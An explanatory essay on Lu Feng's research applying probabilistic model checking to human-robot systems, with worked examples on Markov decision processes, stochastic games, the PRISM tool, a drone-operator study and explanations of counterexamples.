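# Lu Feng on probabilistic model checking for human-robot interaction

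## What Lu Feng sets out to verify, and the tools it takes

Probabilistic model checking uses algorithms to compute whether a system whose behaviour is partly random meets a stated requirement, or how likely it is to do so. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a precise requirement, and software then examines every behaviour the model allows. Computer scientists began developing these algorithms in the 1980s, mainly to prove randomised programs correct (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025, *Probabilistic Model Checking*). Engineers have since used the method on network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and robots. Lu Feng, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, applies it to systems in which a machine works with a person, whose behaviour can't be modelled as exactly as a motor's.

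Feng took a doctorate at Oxford in 2014 under Marta Kwiatkowska, one of the authors of that survey, and then did postdoctoral work at the University of Pennsylvania with Insup Lee, according to PRECISE's *Alumni Spotlight*, a profile from Lee's research centre. The move to Virginia followed in January 2017. In 2020 the US National Science Foundation gave Feng a CAREER award, its grant for younger faculty, for a five-year project on what Feng calls human-cyber-physical systems: machines under software control that work with people. The project abstract, Feng's *CAREER*, gives as examples self-driving cars that occasionally need the driver and industrial robots that work beside people. On a later poster, Feng (2024), in *CAREER*, put the project as two questions. How can engineers verify that such a system is safe when human behaviour is uncertain and varies? And how can they build controllers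 that adapt to what people intend and prefer, and that produce explanations people can follow? (Feng's current research statement, *Research Overview*, puts safety at runtime, while the system is in use, first among its research directions.)

Checking the machine alone may not be enough, as an accident described in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (2015) shows. Feng wrote the paper at Pennsylvania with Clemens Wiltsche, Laura Humphrey and Ufuk Topcu. They report that the operator of a Global Hawk, a large unmanned US Air Force aircraft, commanded it to taxi at 6 knots. Under the control of automated mission planning software, it instead accelerated to 155 knots, ran off the runway and crashed. They attribute the crash to a lack of proper coordination between the operator and the automation.

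Kevin Williams of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose account they cite, gives the details in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (2006). Wherever two consecutive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount, the planning software fixed the speed between them at 155 knots, the speed for a descent. Its developers had not foreseen two taxi waypoints on the ground that differed by that much. The software performed as designed, and the crew did not know what speed it had put into the plan. Williams had called the same thing a software bug in an earlier report, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004). Both descriptions fit, because the code followed its rule and would have passed a check against it, but the rule was wrong for an aircraft whose crew had just told it to taxi.

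The example only partly suits Feng's purpose. A RAND study of the test programme, *Innovative Development*, traces the accident to taxi commands that nobody had validated for that contingency, and a more thorough check of the mission plan might have caught the error without modelling any human. The accident supports including the crew's commands, and what the crew can see, in the model. It is weaker evidence for modelling how people vary, which is the harder part of the project.

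### A robot that meets a person ten times

The tools are easiest to see at work in a small case. The following one is fictitious, numbers included.

A robot in a warehouse meets a worker ten times in a shift. Each time, the worker steps into its path with probability 0.1. If the worker does, the robot fails to stop with probability 0.04 at normal speed or 0.01 at low speed. The warehouse accepts at most a 5% chance of collision over the ten meetings.

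A Markov decision process, or MDP, can represent this. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over the next state. The controller chooses the action. Twelve states are enough here, one for each number of meetings remaining, from ten down to zero, and one for "collision", after which the count no longer matters. The actions are the two speeds. The only model of the worker is the figure 0.1 in the transition probabilities.

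A strategy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. "Always drive at normal speed" is a strategy, and so is "slow down for the last two meetings". Once a strategy has settled every choice, only chance is left, and each event has a definite probability. A requirement is a precise property to check. In the notation that Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, set out, the one for the warehouse reads

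P≤0.05 [ F collision ]

where F stands for "eventually" and P≤0.05 means that the probability of what follows in the brackets must not exceed 0.05.

At normal speed, the chance of a collision in any one meeting is q = 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. Write V(k) for the chance of a collision with k meetings still to come. Then V(0) = 0, and

V(k) = q + (1 − q) × V(k − 1)

because either the collision happens at this meeting or the robot goes on to face the k − 1 that remain. Working back from the end gives 0.4% with one meeting to go, 0.8% with two, and 3.9% with all ten. At low speed q is 0.001 and the total is 1.0%.

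If the controller can choose a different speed at each meeting, the algorithm calculates the chance of collision for both speeds at every step. It keeps the higher result to find the worst strategy, or the lower one to find the best. This method is called value iteration, and most probabilistic model checkers use it. For a requirement with a fixed number of steps, it finishes after a fixed number of rounds, here ten. The worst strategy is to drive at normal speed throughout, which has a 3.9% chance of collision, so every strategy meets the requirement. The engineer has verified this without needing to know how the controller will choose.

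If the worker steps out with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1, normal speed gives 5.8% and fails, while low speed gives 1.5% and passes. The requirement no longer holds under every strategy, but the engineer can use synthesis, in which the algorithm looks for a strategy that does meet it. Driving slowly all day would work. If the time lost to slow driving matters, a better strategy is to drive at normal speed for eight meetings and low speed for two, which gives 4.99%, just inside the limit. Driving at normal speed for nine meetings gives 5.4%, which is over it.

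The two calculations differ only in how often they assume the worker steps out. The robot had the same brakes and the same two speeds in both, and the arithmetic was right both times. The guarantee is about the model, so it applies to the warehouse only as far as the model fits. At normal speed the break-even rate is about 12.8%, so a worker who steps out 13% of the time breaks a requirement that seemed to have room to spare at 10%. Data may not show which side of that value the true rate is on. If someone had watched a hundred meetings and seen the worker step out in ten, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, which is too wide to exclude 12.8% or even 15%. At low speed the break-even rate is about 51%, so the same hundred observations would be enough.

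Kwiatkowska includes this dependence in an example requirement in *Advances and Challenges of Quantitative Verification and Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*: the probability that a semi-autonomous car causes an accident is tolerably low, assuming that the driver is attentive. Verifying this requirement would not show that the risk is tolerable when the driver is inattentive.

A single average can also mislead by hiding differences between workers. Suppose that half of the workers step out with probability 0.05 and the other half with probability 0.15. The average is still 0.1, and at normal speed the chance of collision for a worker picked at random is still 3.9%, but for the careless half it is 5.8%. The robot should slow down for them, but it cannot tell which workers they are.

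This situation can be modeled as a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden and a strategy can depend only on what the controller has observed. The robot starts by giving each kind of worker a probability of one half. If the worker steps out at the first meeting and the robot stops in time, the probability that the worker is careless rises to three quarters, since careless workers step out three times as often. A strategy can therefore have the robot move at normal speed at first and slow down after the worker first steps out. In work on humans and machines, the hidden part is often a state of mind, such as how much a person trusts the machine.

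### When nobody can put a number on the person

All of this requires probabilities for the worker's actions. In the 2015 paper, Feng and colleagues also consider the case in which these probabilities are unavailable, or in which the designers do not want to restrict what the person may do. For this case they use a stochastic two-player game, which is like an MDP except that the controller chooses the action in some states and the human chooses it in the others. The model assigns no probabilities to the human's choices. A strategy for the controller wins if it meets the requirement against every strategy the human could follow.

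In the warehouse, the worker may now step out every time. The chance of a collision over ten meetings is then 33.5% at normal speed and 9.6% at low speed. Neither meets the requirement, and mixing the speeds can't do better than low speed throughout, so no winning strategy exists. But the calculation gives the engineer a target. A robot that failed to stop no more than about once in 195 attempts would meet the requirement with any worker. That is roughly twice as reliable as this robot at low speed, and achieving it may be cheaper than finding out how workers behave.

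No worker steps in front of a robot every time, and Feng and colleagues say explicitly that they do not take the operator to be an adversary. The worst case includes such behavior because the model rules nothing out, and it can be far too pessimistic to design by. An engineer who knows that nobody steps out more than half the time could let the worker choose any probability up to 0.5 at each meeting, and low speed would pass again, at 4.9%.

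There is also a technical reason for the second player. In an ordinary MDP, a single strategy settles every open choice. If the engineer left the worker's choice open, an algorithm looking for the best strategy would therefore choose for the worker too. It would have the worker stay out of the way at all ten meetings and report a collision probability of zero. Feng and colleagues therefore give every human choice a probability in their MDP models and leave human choices open only in games, where a different player makes them.

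### PRISM, and how it differs from simulation

Researchers use software to do these calculations for realistic systems. PRISM, developed by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, takes a model written in its own modelling language and a requirement written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens and in what order. It returns a true-or-false result, a probability or a strategy. An extension, PRISM-games, handles stochastic games. Feng and colleagues used both in their 2015 study of a surveillance drone and its operator. Storm is another widely used probabilistic model checker.

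An engineer could also simulate the warehouse shift thousands of times on a computer and count the collisions. Specialists call this statistical model checking when the result comes with a stated confidence. It works well for one fixed strategy. About 5,800 simulated shifts at normal speed would estimate the 3.9% figure to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence, and a computer can run them in moments. But each simulated shift needs a strategy chosen beforehand, and there are 1,024 ways to assign two speeds to ten meetings. A thousand runs of one strategy reveal little about the others, and in a game each strategy would have to be tested against everything the worker might do. Value iteration covers all of them in ten rounds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore recommend simulation mainly for models with no open choices.

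Exhaustive computation has limits. For requirements with no bound on the number of steps, value iteration only approaches the exact answer, although newer variants give sound bounds on the error. Model size is a more serious limit, because each extra feature, such as the robot's position, its battery or the worker's fatigue, multiplies the number of states. Feng and colleagues put PRISM's capacity for MDPs at up to ten billion states, and a model with enough features can exceed that. The engineer therefore has to leave some features out, and the result is exhaustive only for the simplified model.

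*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes a real counterpart to the warehouse. It uses PRISM to find the probability that a farm robot injures a person with ultraviolet light as it moves from one row of plants to the next. Much of the work lay in building the model. The engineers drew the system in a modelling language for robots, and a tool translated the drawing into PRISM's language. The resulting model was larger than they had expected. They also had difficulty modelling time, because a person and a robot act independently, which is hard to express with a single clock for both.

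## Modelling a human operator and computing the guarantee

The 2015 drone study applies these tools to a human operator. Its journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), appeared a year later. A drone photographs six waypoints on a road network. It flies itself, while the operator steers the camera and judges each image. If an image is bad, the operator has the drone loiter, circling the same spot for another try. At three of the waypoints, called checkpoints, the operator also picks the road the drone takes next. Parts of the map are restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

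Feng and colleagues want a strategy for the drone that does well given what this operator may do. They need a human model first.

### Step one: the operator

In their first model, each of the operator's actions has a probability. For each image, the workload is low or high with equal probability. In the baseline case, the operator gets a good image with probability 0.9 at low workload and 0.8 at high workload. A counter records how many images the operator has processed. Once the count passes a fatigue threshold T, both probabilities of getting a good image drop to a fraction f of their starting values.

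The effect of fatigue is easy to work out by hand. A rested operator succeeds with probability 0.85, the average of 0.9 and 0.8. With f = 0.7 the two figures become 0.63 and 0.56, and the average falls to 0.595. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p. That gives about 0.18 repeat loiters per waypoint for a rested operator and 0.68 for a tired one. A loiter takes 10 time units, so the expected delay at each waypoint rises from 1.8 to 6.8 units. (The calculation draws the workload afresh for every attempt, as does the code that the researchers published in PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*.)

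Flying from one point on the map to the next takes 60 units. Fatigue adds 5 units per waypoint, a twelfth of one flight leg.

### Step two: the drone's best strategy

The drone's model has 63 states: the six waypoints, eight angles of approach around each, and nine points along the roads. Feng and colleagues compose it with the operator model, so that each state of the combined model pairs a drone state with an operator state. The two models change state together on the actions they share, "loiter" and "fly", and separately on the rest. The combined model has about 60,000 states because its states also record the fatigue counter, the workload, the last image and the waypoints already covered.

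Only the drone's choices remain open in this MDP, so PRISM can look for the best strategy. For a mission that starts at waypoint w1 and must also cover w2 and w6, the query is

R{"time"}min=? [ F w1 & w2 & w6 ]

which asks for the smallest expected time until the drone has visited all three. The method is value iteration, as in the warehouse, with time in place of collisions. Write V(s) for the expected time still to go from state s, and c(s, a) for the time that action a takes there. Then

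V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. V is zero once the mission is complete.

The drone's best plan depends on its operator. Feng and colleagues take the same mission, count one unit of fuel per flight leg and compare two operators with fixed habits. The first always avoids restricted zones, so the best plan is to fly to w6 first and come back through w1 to reach w2, which uses 8 units. The second tends to send the drone into a restricted zone, perhaps for lack of training. The best plan is then to fly to w2 first, because from there this operator will choose the short road to w6. This route uses 5 units and passes through the zone.

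The plan that uses less fuel is better only by that measure. Fuel was the algorithm's only objective, so it applied no penalty for the zone and planned the route around the second operator's bad habit.

### Time against risk

Feng and colleagues therefore add a second objective, the expected number of visits to restricted zones. No single strategy is best for both objectives, but PRISM can compute the Pareto curve, the set of pairs of values at which neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. With the baseline operator, the fastest strategy takes about 400 time units and makes 0.75 visits on average. Reducing the visits to zero takes at least 1,040 units.

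Both ends of the curve can be rebuilt by hand from the published code. The code leaves open how often the operator picks the risky road at w2, but a probability of one half, with one sixth for each of the other three roads, reproduces the published figures. The fast plan flies to w2, which takes 120 units. If the operator picks the risky road, the drone follows it through the zone to w6 in another 180. If the operator sends it back the way it came, it goes round by w1 in 300. On either of the other two roads, it turns round at the first point, returns to w2 at a cost of 120, and lets the operator choose again. The expected flying time V from w2 onwards satisfies

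V = 1/2 × 180 + 1/6 × 300 + 1/3 × (120 + V)

so V is 270 and the whole flight takes 390 units, plus a few for loitering. The drone ends up on the risky road three times out of four, hence the 0.75.

The safe plan differs only in that the drone also turns back from the risky road, just short of the zone, and keeps returning to w2 until the operator happens to send it back towards w1. That takes six visits to w2 on average and 1,020 units of flying, and loitering makes up the rest.

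This strategy is the best one against the model, but it would be a strange way to treat a real operator. The drone undoes the operator's decision at the first opportunity and asks again until it gets the road it needs. The modelled operator draws from the same probabilities every time. A real one would surely notice by the third reversal, and might take over or insist. The safe end of the curve therefore relies on the implausible assumption that people's choices are independent of what the drone did with their last one.

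Between the two ends, the drone can mix. If it flew the fast plan on half its missions and the safe plan on the other half, it would average about 720 units and 0.375 zone visits, and the true curve can only be as good or better. Feng and colleagues intend the curve as a display for the operator, who picks a point and gets the strategy that achieves it. (*Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, a later paper, reuses the drone for the case in which the operator's preference between time and risk is itself uncertain.)

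Each point on the curve is a pair of averages, which can hide a long tail. Under the safe plan as rebuilt above, about one mission in nine needs 13 or more visits to w2 and at least 1,860 units of flying. *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking* (Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, 2024) extends PRISM to compute the whole distribution of a cost and to search for strategies that minimise the average over its worst outcomes rather than the overall average. On an adapted version of the drone model with a different time scale, this lowered the worst-outcome average only from 169.6 to 169.1 and raised the overall average from 124 to 135. On a betting game, it lowered the worst-outcome average from 98.0 to 92.2 but made the overall average much worse.

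### Step three: dropping the route probabilities

Even a good record of past missions won't cover an operator who redirects the drone for a reason the designers didn't anticipate. Feng and colleagues therefore build a second version as a stochastic two-player game, in which the operator is free to choose the roads at checkpoints and the angles at all waypoints. This version doesn't assume how likely the operator is to make each choice, but it still assigns probabilities to image quality, workload and fatigue.

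An unrestricted operator can block the mission whatever strategy the drone follows. Feng and colleagues give the example of an operator who sends the drone round the loop w2, w6, w5 forever, so that it never covers the remaining waypoints.

Their remedy is to assume that, at each checkpoint, the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone with a delegation probability d, and otherwise chooses freely. This is a weaker assumption than a full distribution over roads. The delegation probability also doesn't depend on the map, so an engineer could estimate it from how often operators delegated in training or on past missions.

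A short calculation shows what it buys. Take the mission to w1, w2 and w6 again. The fastest route has five legs, or 300 units. In the worst case, the operator uses every choice at w2 to send the drone the wrong way, which costs 120 units for the trip out and back. On average this happens (1 − d)/d times before the operator delegates, so the expected flying time is

300 + 120 × (1 − d)/d

or 300 units if the operator always delegates, 420 if half the time, and 480 at d = 0.4. The curves that Feng and colleagues plot for delegation probabilities between 0.4 and 1 lie in the same range, between 300 and 500 units with loitering included. As d approaches zero the expression grows without limit.

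They report an expected time of around 3,500 units with no delegation. They compare this with the much shorter times in the MDP, where the fastest strategy took about 400, to show how much the weaker assumption increases the expected time. The time should increase, but the figure is puzzling. If the operator can keep the mission from ever finishing, the expected time is infinite, and they don't explain how they got a finite number.

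They are more careful with the Pareto curves, and say that those for the game and the MDP can't be compared directly. The game's curves for operators of different accuracy assume a delegation probability of 0.1, while the MDP's assume particular route probabilities. In both sets, a more accurate operator needs fewer loiters and the mission ends sooner.

Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues (2021) rule out the blocking operator in another way. In *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards*, they adapt the drone game and assume that the operator is fair, meaning that an option which keeps coming up can't be refused for ever. They prove that the drone then has an optimal strategy that needs no memory. Fairness is enough for their drone, which collects rewards for successful images, but it would not be enough for a deadline. An operator who delegates once in a million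 times, or even less often, is still fair, so fairness alone sets no limit on the expected duration. To set one, somebody has to supply a number such as d.

### The admissible operating region

The MDP and the unrestricted game are two extremes, with other models between them. If a checkpoint has three roads, X, Y and Z, any probability distribution over them is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for an operator who always picks X, always Y or always Z. Feng and colleagues call the set of distributions that a guarantee is meant to cover the admissible operating region. This region is a single point in the MDP and the whole triangle in the unrestricted game. An engineer can instead draw a smaller region around the behaviour that seems plausible, and the operator in the game may use any distribution inside it. The warehouse worker who could step out with any probability up to 0.5 was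 an example.

The drone's safe plan shows how the time the engineer can promise increases when the operator's behaviour is known only to lie within a region. When the probability of picking the risky road was exactly one half, the plan took 1,020 units of flying time. Suppose instead that the engineer knows only that this probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the operator divides the remaining probability equally among the other roads. In the worst case, 0.6, the drone needs 7.5 visits to w2 on average, and the time the engineer can promise rises to 1,200. If the region includes an operator who always picks the risky road, the engineer cannot guarantee anything.

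A single point gives the most precise figures and plans that suit a particular person. It makes sense where there are good records of that person on that kind of route. A larger region suits services where crews change or operators must be free to improvise, and its guarantee still holds if the estimates are moderately wrong. But it leads to slower plans, or to no plan at all. Feng and colleagues propose starting with a wide region and shrinking it where the worst case does the most harm. Whatever the region's size, the guarantee no longer holds once an operator's behaviour falls outside it.

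### Where the numbers came from

Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators. They call their figures fictional, chosen to follow trends in research on human performance and to demonstrate the method. Some of these trends have decent support. In a study they cite, Makeig and colleagues found that people watching for signals responded less after as little as three minutes, and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial rate. A discount factor of 0.7 is close to that, though a single drop after ten images only crudely approximates a decline that begins within minutes.

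The route probabilities have no such support, yet varying them shifted the Pareto curves most, and irregularly. Feng and colleagues found a clear but smaller shift when they varied the operator's accuracy, and a smaller one still when they varied fatigue. The costs in the model explain much of this, since a tired operator adds 5 units at a waypoint while one unwelcome turn adds 120. Fatigue also has little effect because the fast plan for three waypoints needs only three or four images, and the baseline operator tires after ten. For the routes, Feng and colleagues suggest a library of behaviour patterns learned from data, but no such library existed yet.

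The published code also appears to contain a mistake. In the game version, a tired operator under high workload always gets a good image, because both outcomes of the random draw lead to "good". With the baseline numbers, the probability should be 0.56. It isn't clear whether the code behind the published curves contained the same line. PRISM would not have caught the mistake, because it computes correct results for whatever model it is given.

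*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a survey that Topcu co-wrote, describes using such models to question the assumptions behind a design before anyone builds it, as well as for proof. The drone study is more convincing when judged by that use, because its most useful finding doesn't need the invented numbers to be exact. An engineer who has only a few days to observe operators should record which roads they choose before measuring how soon they tire.

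## Finding and explaining why a plan breaks its requirement

When a plan fails its requirement, the engineer needs to know why, as well as the computed value. In ordinary model checking, which ignores probabilities, if a bad state is reachable, the software returns a counterexample, a path through the model that ends there. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2014), in *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification*, quote Edmund Clarke, a pioneer of model checking, as saying that some people use the method only for its counterexamples.

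### Why one bad path is not enough

One path is rarely enough to show that a plan breaks a requirement that contains a probability. At normal speed, and with the worker who steps out 15% of the time, the fictitious warehouse robot has a 5.8% chance of a collision, over the limit of 5%. But a collision at the first meeting has a probability of only 0.6%, and a collision at any later meeting is slightly less likely. Nine of the ten possible paths to a collision, with a total probability of 5.3%, are needed to show that the robot breaks the limit.

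A person can still read nine paths, but in larger models the number of paths needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem, so Wimmer and colleagues use a critical subsystem instead. It consists of some of the model's states and the transitions between them, with every step out of this selection treated as harmless. If the probability of reaching the bad state still exceeds the limit, the subsystem is enough to prove the violation, because the rest of the model could only add to that probability. In the warehouse, ten of the twelve states are enough. In an MDP, the requirement must hold under every strategy, so the critical subsystem comes with one strategy that violates it.

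A critical subsystem is never larger than the model, but finding the smallest one in an MDP is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The model checker does not produce this subsystem as a by-product. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) explain in a survey of the field that probabilistic counterexamples need separate algorithms.

### The fewest sentences

Even a small critical subsystem is a diagram of states and probabilities, which is hard to read. Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language*, look for the counterexample that they can describe in the fewest sentences. Feng wrote the paper with Mahsa Ghasemi, Kai-Wei Chang and Ufuk Topcu. Every sentence follows one template:

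The robot ⟨action⟩ when ⟨proposition⟩.

The proposition is either a label the model attaches to states, such as "in charging station", or a combination of labels. An explanation is sound if each sentence describes what the robot does in at least one state of the counterexample. It is complete if, for each state of the counterexample, exactly one sentence describes the robot's action.

Their example is a warehouse of nine cells:

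| 1: charging station | 2 | 3: delivery area |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8: pick-up area | 9: human zone |

The robot starts in cell 1 and must fetch parts from cell 8 and take them to cell 3. Its moves can fail. For example, if it tries to move south from cell 1, it reaches cell 4 with probability 0.9 and slips east into cell 2 with probability 0.1. The robot stops if it enters the human zone, and the requirement is that the probability of entering is at most 0.3.

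Feng and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. It has these variables:

- p(s), between 0 and 1, tracks the probability of reaching the human zone from state s within the counterexample.
- θ(s, a) is 1 if the strategy takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.
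- μ(a, l) is 1 if the explanation includes the sentence "The robot a when l", and 0 otherwise.

The objective is to minimise the number of sentences, Σ μ(a, l). The first constraint requires a violation. With λ for the limit, here 0.3, it reads

p(start) > λ

For each target state, here only the human zone,

p(s) = 1

because the robot is already there. For every other state s and every action a available in it,

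p(s) ≤ 1 − θ(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)

If the strategy takes action a, then 1 − θ(s, a) is zero, and p(s) cannot exceed the average of the values at the next states, weighted by their probabilities. For moving south from cell 1, that average is 0.9 × p(4) + 0.1 × p(2). If the strategy does not take a, the right-hand side is at least 1 and restricts nothing. A further constraint,

p(s) ≤ Σ θ(s, a)

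summed over the actions, sets p(s) to zero wherever the strategy takes no action. That keeps the program from counting a state whose behaviour it has not settled. The last constraint ties the strategy to the sentences:

θ(s, a) ≤ Σ μ(a, l)

where the sum runs over the labels, or combinations of labels, that hold in s. If the robot takes an action in a state, at least one sentence in the explanation must describe it.

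With single labels only, the example needs 9 variables for the probabilities, 11 for the strategy and 60 for the sentences (five actions times twelve labels). The solution is a counterexample with six states. One sentence per state would make six sentences, but four are enough:

| Cell | Robot's action | Label, with six sentences | Label, with four sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves south | in charging station | north of pick-up area |
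| 4 | moves south | south of charging station | north of pick-up area |
| 5 | moves south | north of pick-up area | north of pick-up area |
| 7 | moves east | west of pick-up area | west of pick-up area |
| 8 | moves north | in pick-up area | in pick-up area |
| 9 | stops | in human zone | in human zone |

Cells 1, 4 and 5 share a label and an action, so one sentence covers all three. A separate algorithm then orders the sentences by following the robot's moves from the start. As printed, the algorithm doesn't record which cells it has processed, so it would loop between cells 5 and 8 forever, though this is easy to fix.

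The same circle breaks the requirement. The robot moves north out of the pick-up area, then south from cell 5 back into it, and each time it leaves, it may slip east into the human zone. Suppose it slips east with probability 0.1 on every move north or south, as it does at the start. Its first departure from the pick-up area then adds only about 9% to the risk. The risk passes 30% on the fifth departure and reaches about 47% over all departures.

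A careful reader could find the circle in the four sentences, even though they leave out probabilities and the fact that the robot goes round repeatedly. The reader might also work out the cause. The model's states record which cell the robot is in but not whether it has collected its parts, so a strategy with one action per cell must take the same action in cell 5 on the way in and on the way out. The engineer may then decide to correct the model before changing the robot.

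### Results on larger maps

Feng and colleagues tested the method on grids from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50, with a limit of 0.1 on the probability of entering the human zone. The grids include a magnetic field that disturbs the robot's sensors and makes it slip. For comparison, they implemented the method of Wimmer and colleagues, which minimises the number of states. They ran both methods on a laptop with a time limit of one hour.

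| Grid | Fewest states: size of counterexample | Fewest states: time | Fewest sentences: size of counterexample | Fewest sentences: sentences | Fewest sentences: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 9 states | 0.11 s | 9 states | 3 | 1.39 s |
| 20 by 20 | 19 states | 24.86 s | 39 states | 3 | 4.43 s |
| 30 by 30 | none | over 1 hour | 29 states | 3 | 1.54 s |
| 40 by 40 | none | over 1 hour | 79 states | 3 | 17.45 s |
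| 50 by 50 | none | over 1 hour | 99 states | 3 | 32.33 s |

Three sentences are much quicker to read than a list of 99 states. But a short explanation can describe a needlessly large counterexample. On the 20 by 20 grid, the new method used 39 states when 19 would have been enough. Its objective counts only sentences, so adding more states covered by a sentence already in the explanation doesn't change the count.

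The running times are difficult to compare directly. Both programs have 56 real-valued variables on the smallest grid and 156 on the next, but on the 30 by 30 grid the new program has 291 and the older one has 900, one for every cell. Feng and colleagues seem to have removed irrelevant cells from the model only for the new method, which may account for part of the gap in running times. They also give the older method a different task, finding the smallest counterexample. Wimmer and colleagues point out that a solver stopped early still returns the best subsystem found so far, along with a bound on how much smaller the best possible one could be.

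### Loops that never reach the target

The printed constraints also allow a false counterexample. Suppose a strategy sends the robot back and forth between cells A and B, and the robot never slips. It will never enter the human zone, but the constraints on its moves require only that p(A) ≤ p(B) and p(B) ≤ p(A), and both hold if p(A) and p(B) are 1. The program could therefore treat this harmless loop as certain entry into the human zone, and return it as the counterexample if it takes fewer sentences to describe than a real one.

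Wimmer and colleagues describe this problem with the same pair of inequalities, and they insist that the constraints they add to prevent it are necessary. They give a number to each state from which some strategy could avoid the target altogether. The chosen action must lead to at least one selected state with a higher number, or to a state from which no strategy can avoid the target. The numbers can't keep rising around a closed loop, so the program can't select a loop without a way out towards the target.

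Feng and colleagues cite that paper, and their constraint on the robot's moves matches the one in it, but their printed program omits the safeguard. Their proof sketch does not discuss loops. As stated, their theorem that the program always finds a minimal, sound and complete explanation does not hold for every MDP. The omission does not affect the nine-cell example, because its loop leads into the human zone. The larger runs may also be unaffected. A 10 by 10 grid has 180 pairs of neighbouring cells, but its model has only 208 transitions. If the robot could move both ways between most neighbours, there would be nearly twice as many transitions, so most moves probably go one way, which would limit the number of possible loops.

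The last constraint has a smaller fault. It applies only to states outside the target, so nothing requires a sentence about cell 9. The program as printed would leave out "The robot stops when in human zone", although the worked example includes it.

Adding the missing constraints would repair the program but would not make every sentence true of the whole map. Cell 2 also lies north of the pick-up area, but it isn't in the counterexample, and the robot may do something else there. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence describes the robot's action in at least one state with that label, not necessarily in all of them. A reader would naturally take "when north of pick-up area" to mean always. The model also represents the person only as a zone on the map. Nobody walks into the robot's path or changes its route, so the explanation can only identify something the robot does.

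### Do the explanations help anyone?

In 2018, Feng and colleagues argued that natural language is easier to interpret than any earlier form of explanation. These include the form that Feng, Humphrey and colleagues tried for drone missions in *Human-interpretable diagnostic information for robotic planning systems* (2016). Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe it as a counterexample made up of a sequence of "plays", which capture the mission's high-level objectives. The 2018 claim is plausible, but Feng and colleagues did not test their sentences on readers, and only such a study could establish it.

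Feng later ran such a study on a related kind of explanation. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) explain why a robot takes one action instead of another on its chosen route, rather than why a plan violates its requirement. Their explanations use three concepts. Selectiveness means explaining only the critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference. Responsibility measures how much worse an action is than the best alternative. Constrictiveness measures how few critical choices an action leaves for later.

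In one example, a robot in cell 10 of a 25-cell grid can move east or south. The expected remaining distance is 5.667 if it moves east and 9.667 if it moves south, and this difference of 4 makes the cell critical. Moving east also leaves four critical choices for later, compared with two for south. The explanation generated for the user is that the robot moves east because this leads to the shortest and most flexible route.

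They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw three maps of 10 by 10 cells, with seven types of explanation for each, and rated on five-point scales how well they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. Giving either distance or flexibility as the reason for an action raised understanding, but only distance raised trust noticeably. Explaining only the critical states lowered both ratings, though people finished faster.

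The explanation that combined all three ingredients did not increase understanding as Chen and colleagues had predicted. They still write in their abstract that contrastive explanations can help to increase it, which is true of the reasons taken separately. The combined explanation did save time, but the timer ran until people had answered all the questions, so a shorter time could reflect easier reading or less care. The statistical results also need caution because the tests treat 2,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave 21 of them. This matters most for time, where the differences were smallest.

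The 2018 method treats explanations with fewer sentences as better, but people may not prefer the shortest explanation. When people chose between a full account of the route and one limited to critical states, 57.7% preferred the full account and 26.3% the shorter one. This evidence is indirect, because the 2018 method shortens its explanations by grouping states and still covers all of them.

Another problem with asking people whether they understand is that they can wrongly believe they do. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* measures understanding better, by testing whether users can correctly judge if the robot had another available plan they would have preferred. An abstract on CPS-VO, an online hub for cyber-physical systems research, appears to report the same experiment, in which the explanations significantly improved users' understanding. A comparable test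 of the 2018 method would give engineers a faulty plan, with or without the sentences, and count how many find the fault.

### When the cause is a human choice

If a plan fails because of what a person might do, the engineer can't simply correct the person, but may be able to show that the behaviour is less likely than the model allows. In the 2015 drone paper, Feng and colleagues describe directed game refinement, a procedure for narrowing a wide admissible operating region. The engineer analyses the game to find which corner of the region, meaning which extreme pattern of human choices, limits performance most. Someone then collects data on how operators really behave at that point. The engineer redraws the region to fit the data, solves the game again, and repeats the process until performance is satisfactory.

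The drone's safe plan has a guaranteed flying time of 1,200 units, calculated from the upper end of the region, where the operator picks the risky road with probability 0.6. If data on that one choice lowered the upper end to 0.55, the guarantee would improve to 1,100. For an operator whose true rate is one half, estimating the rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 380 recorded decisions. Collecting them would take many missions, but far fewer than estimating every choice on the map as precisely.

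Feng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical checkpoint and report no run of it.

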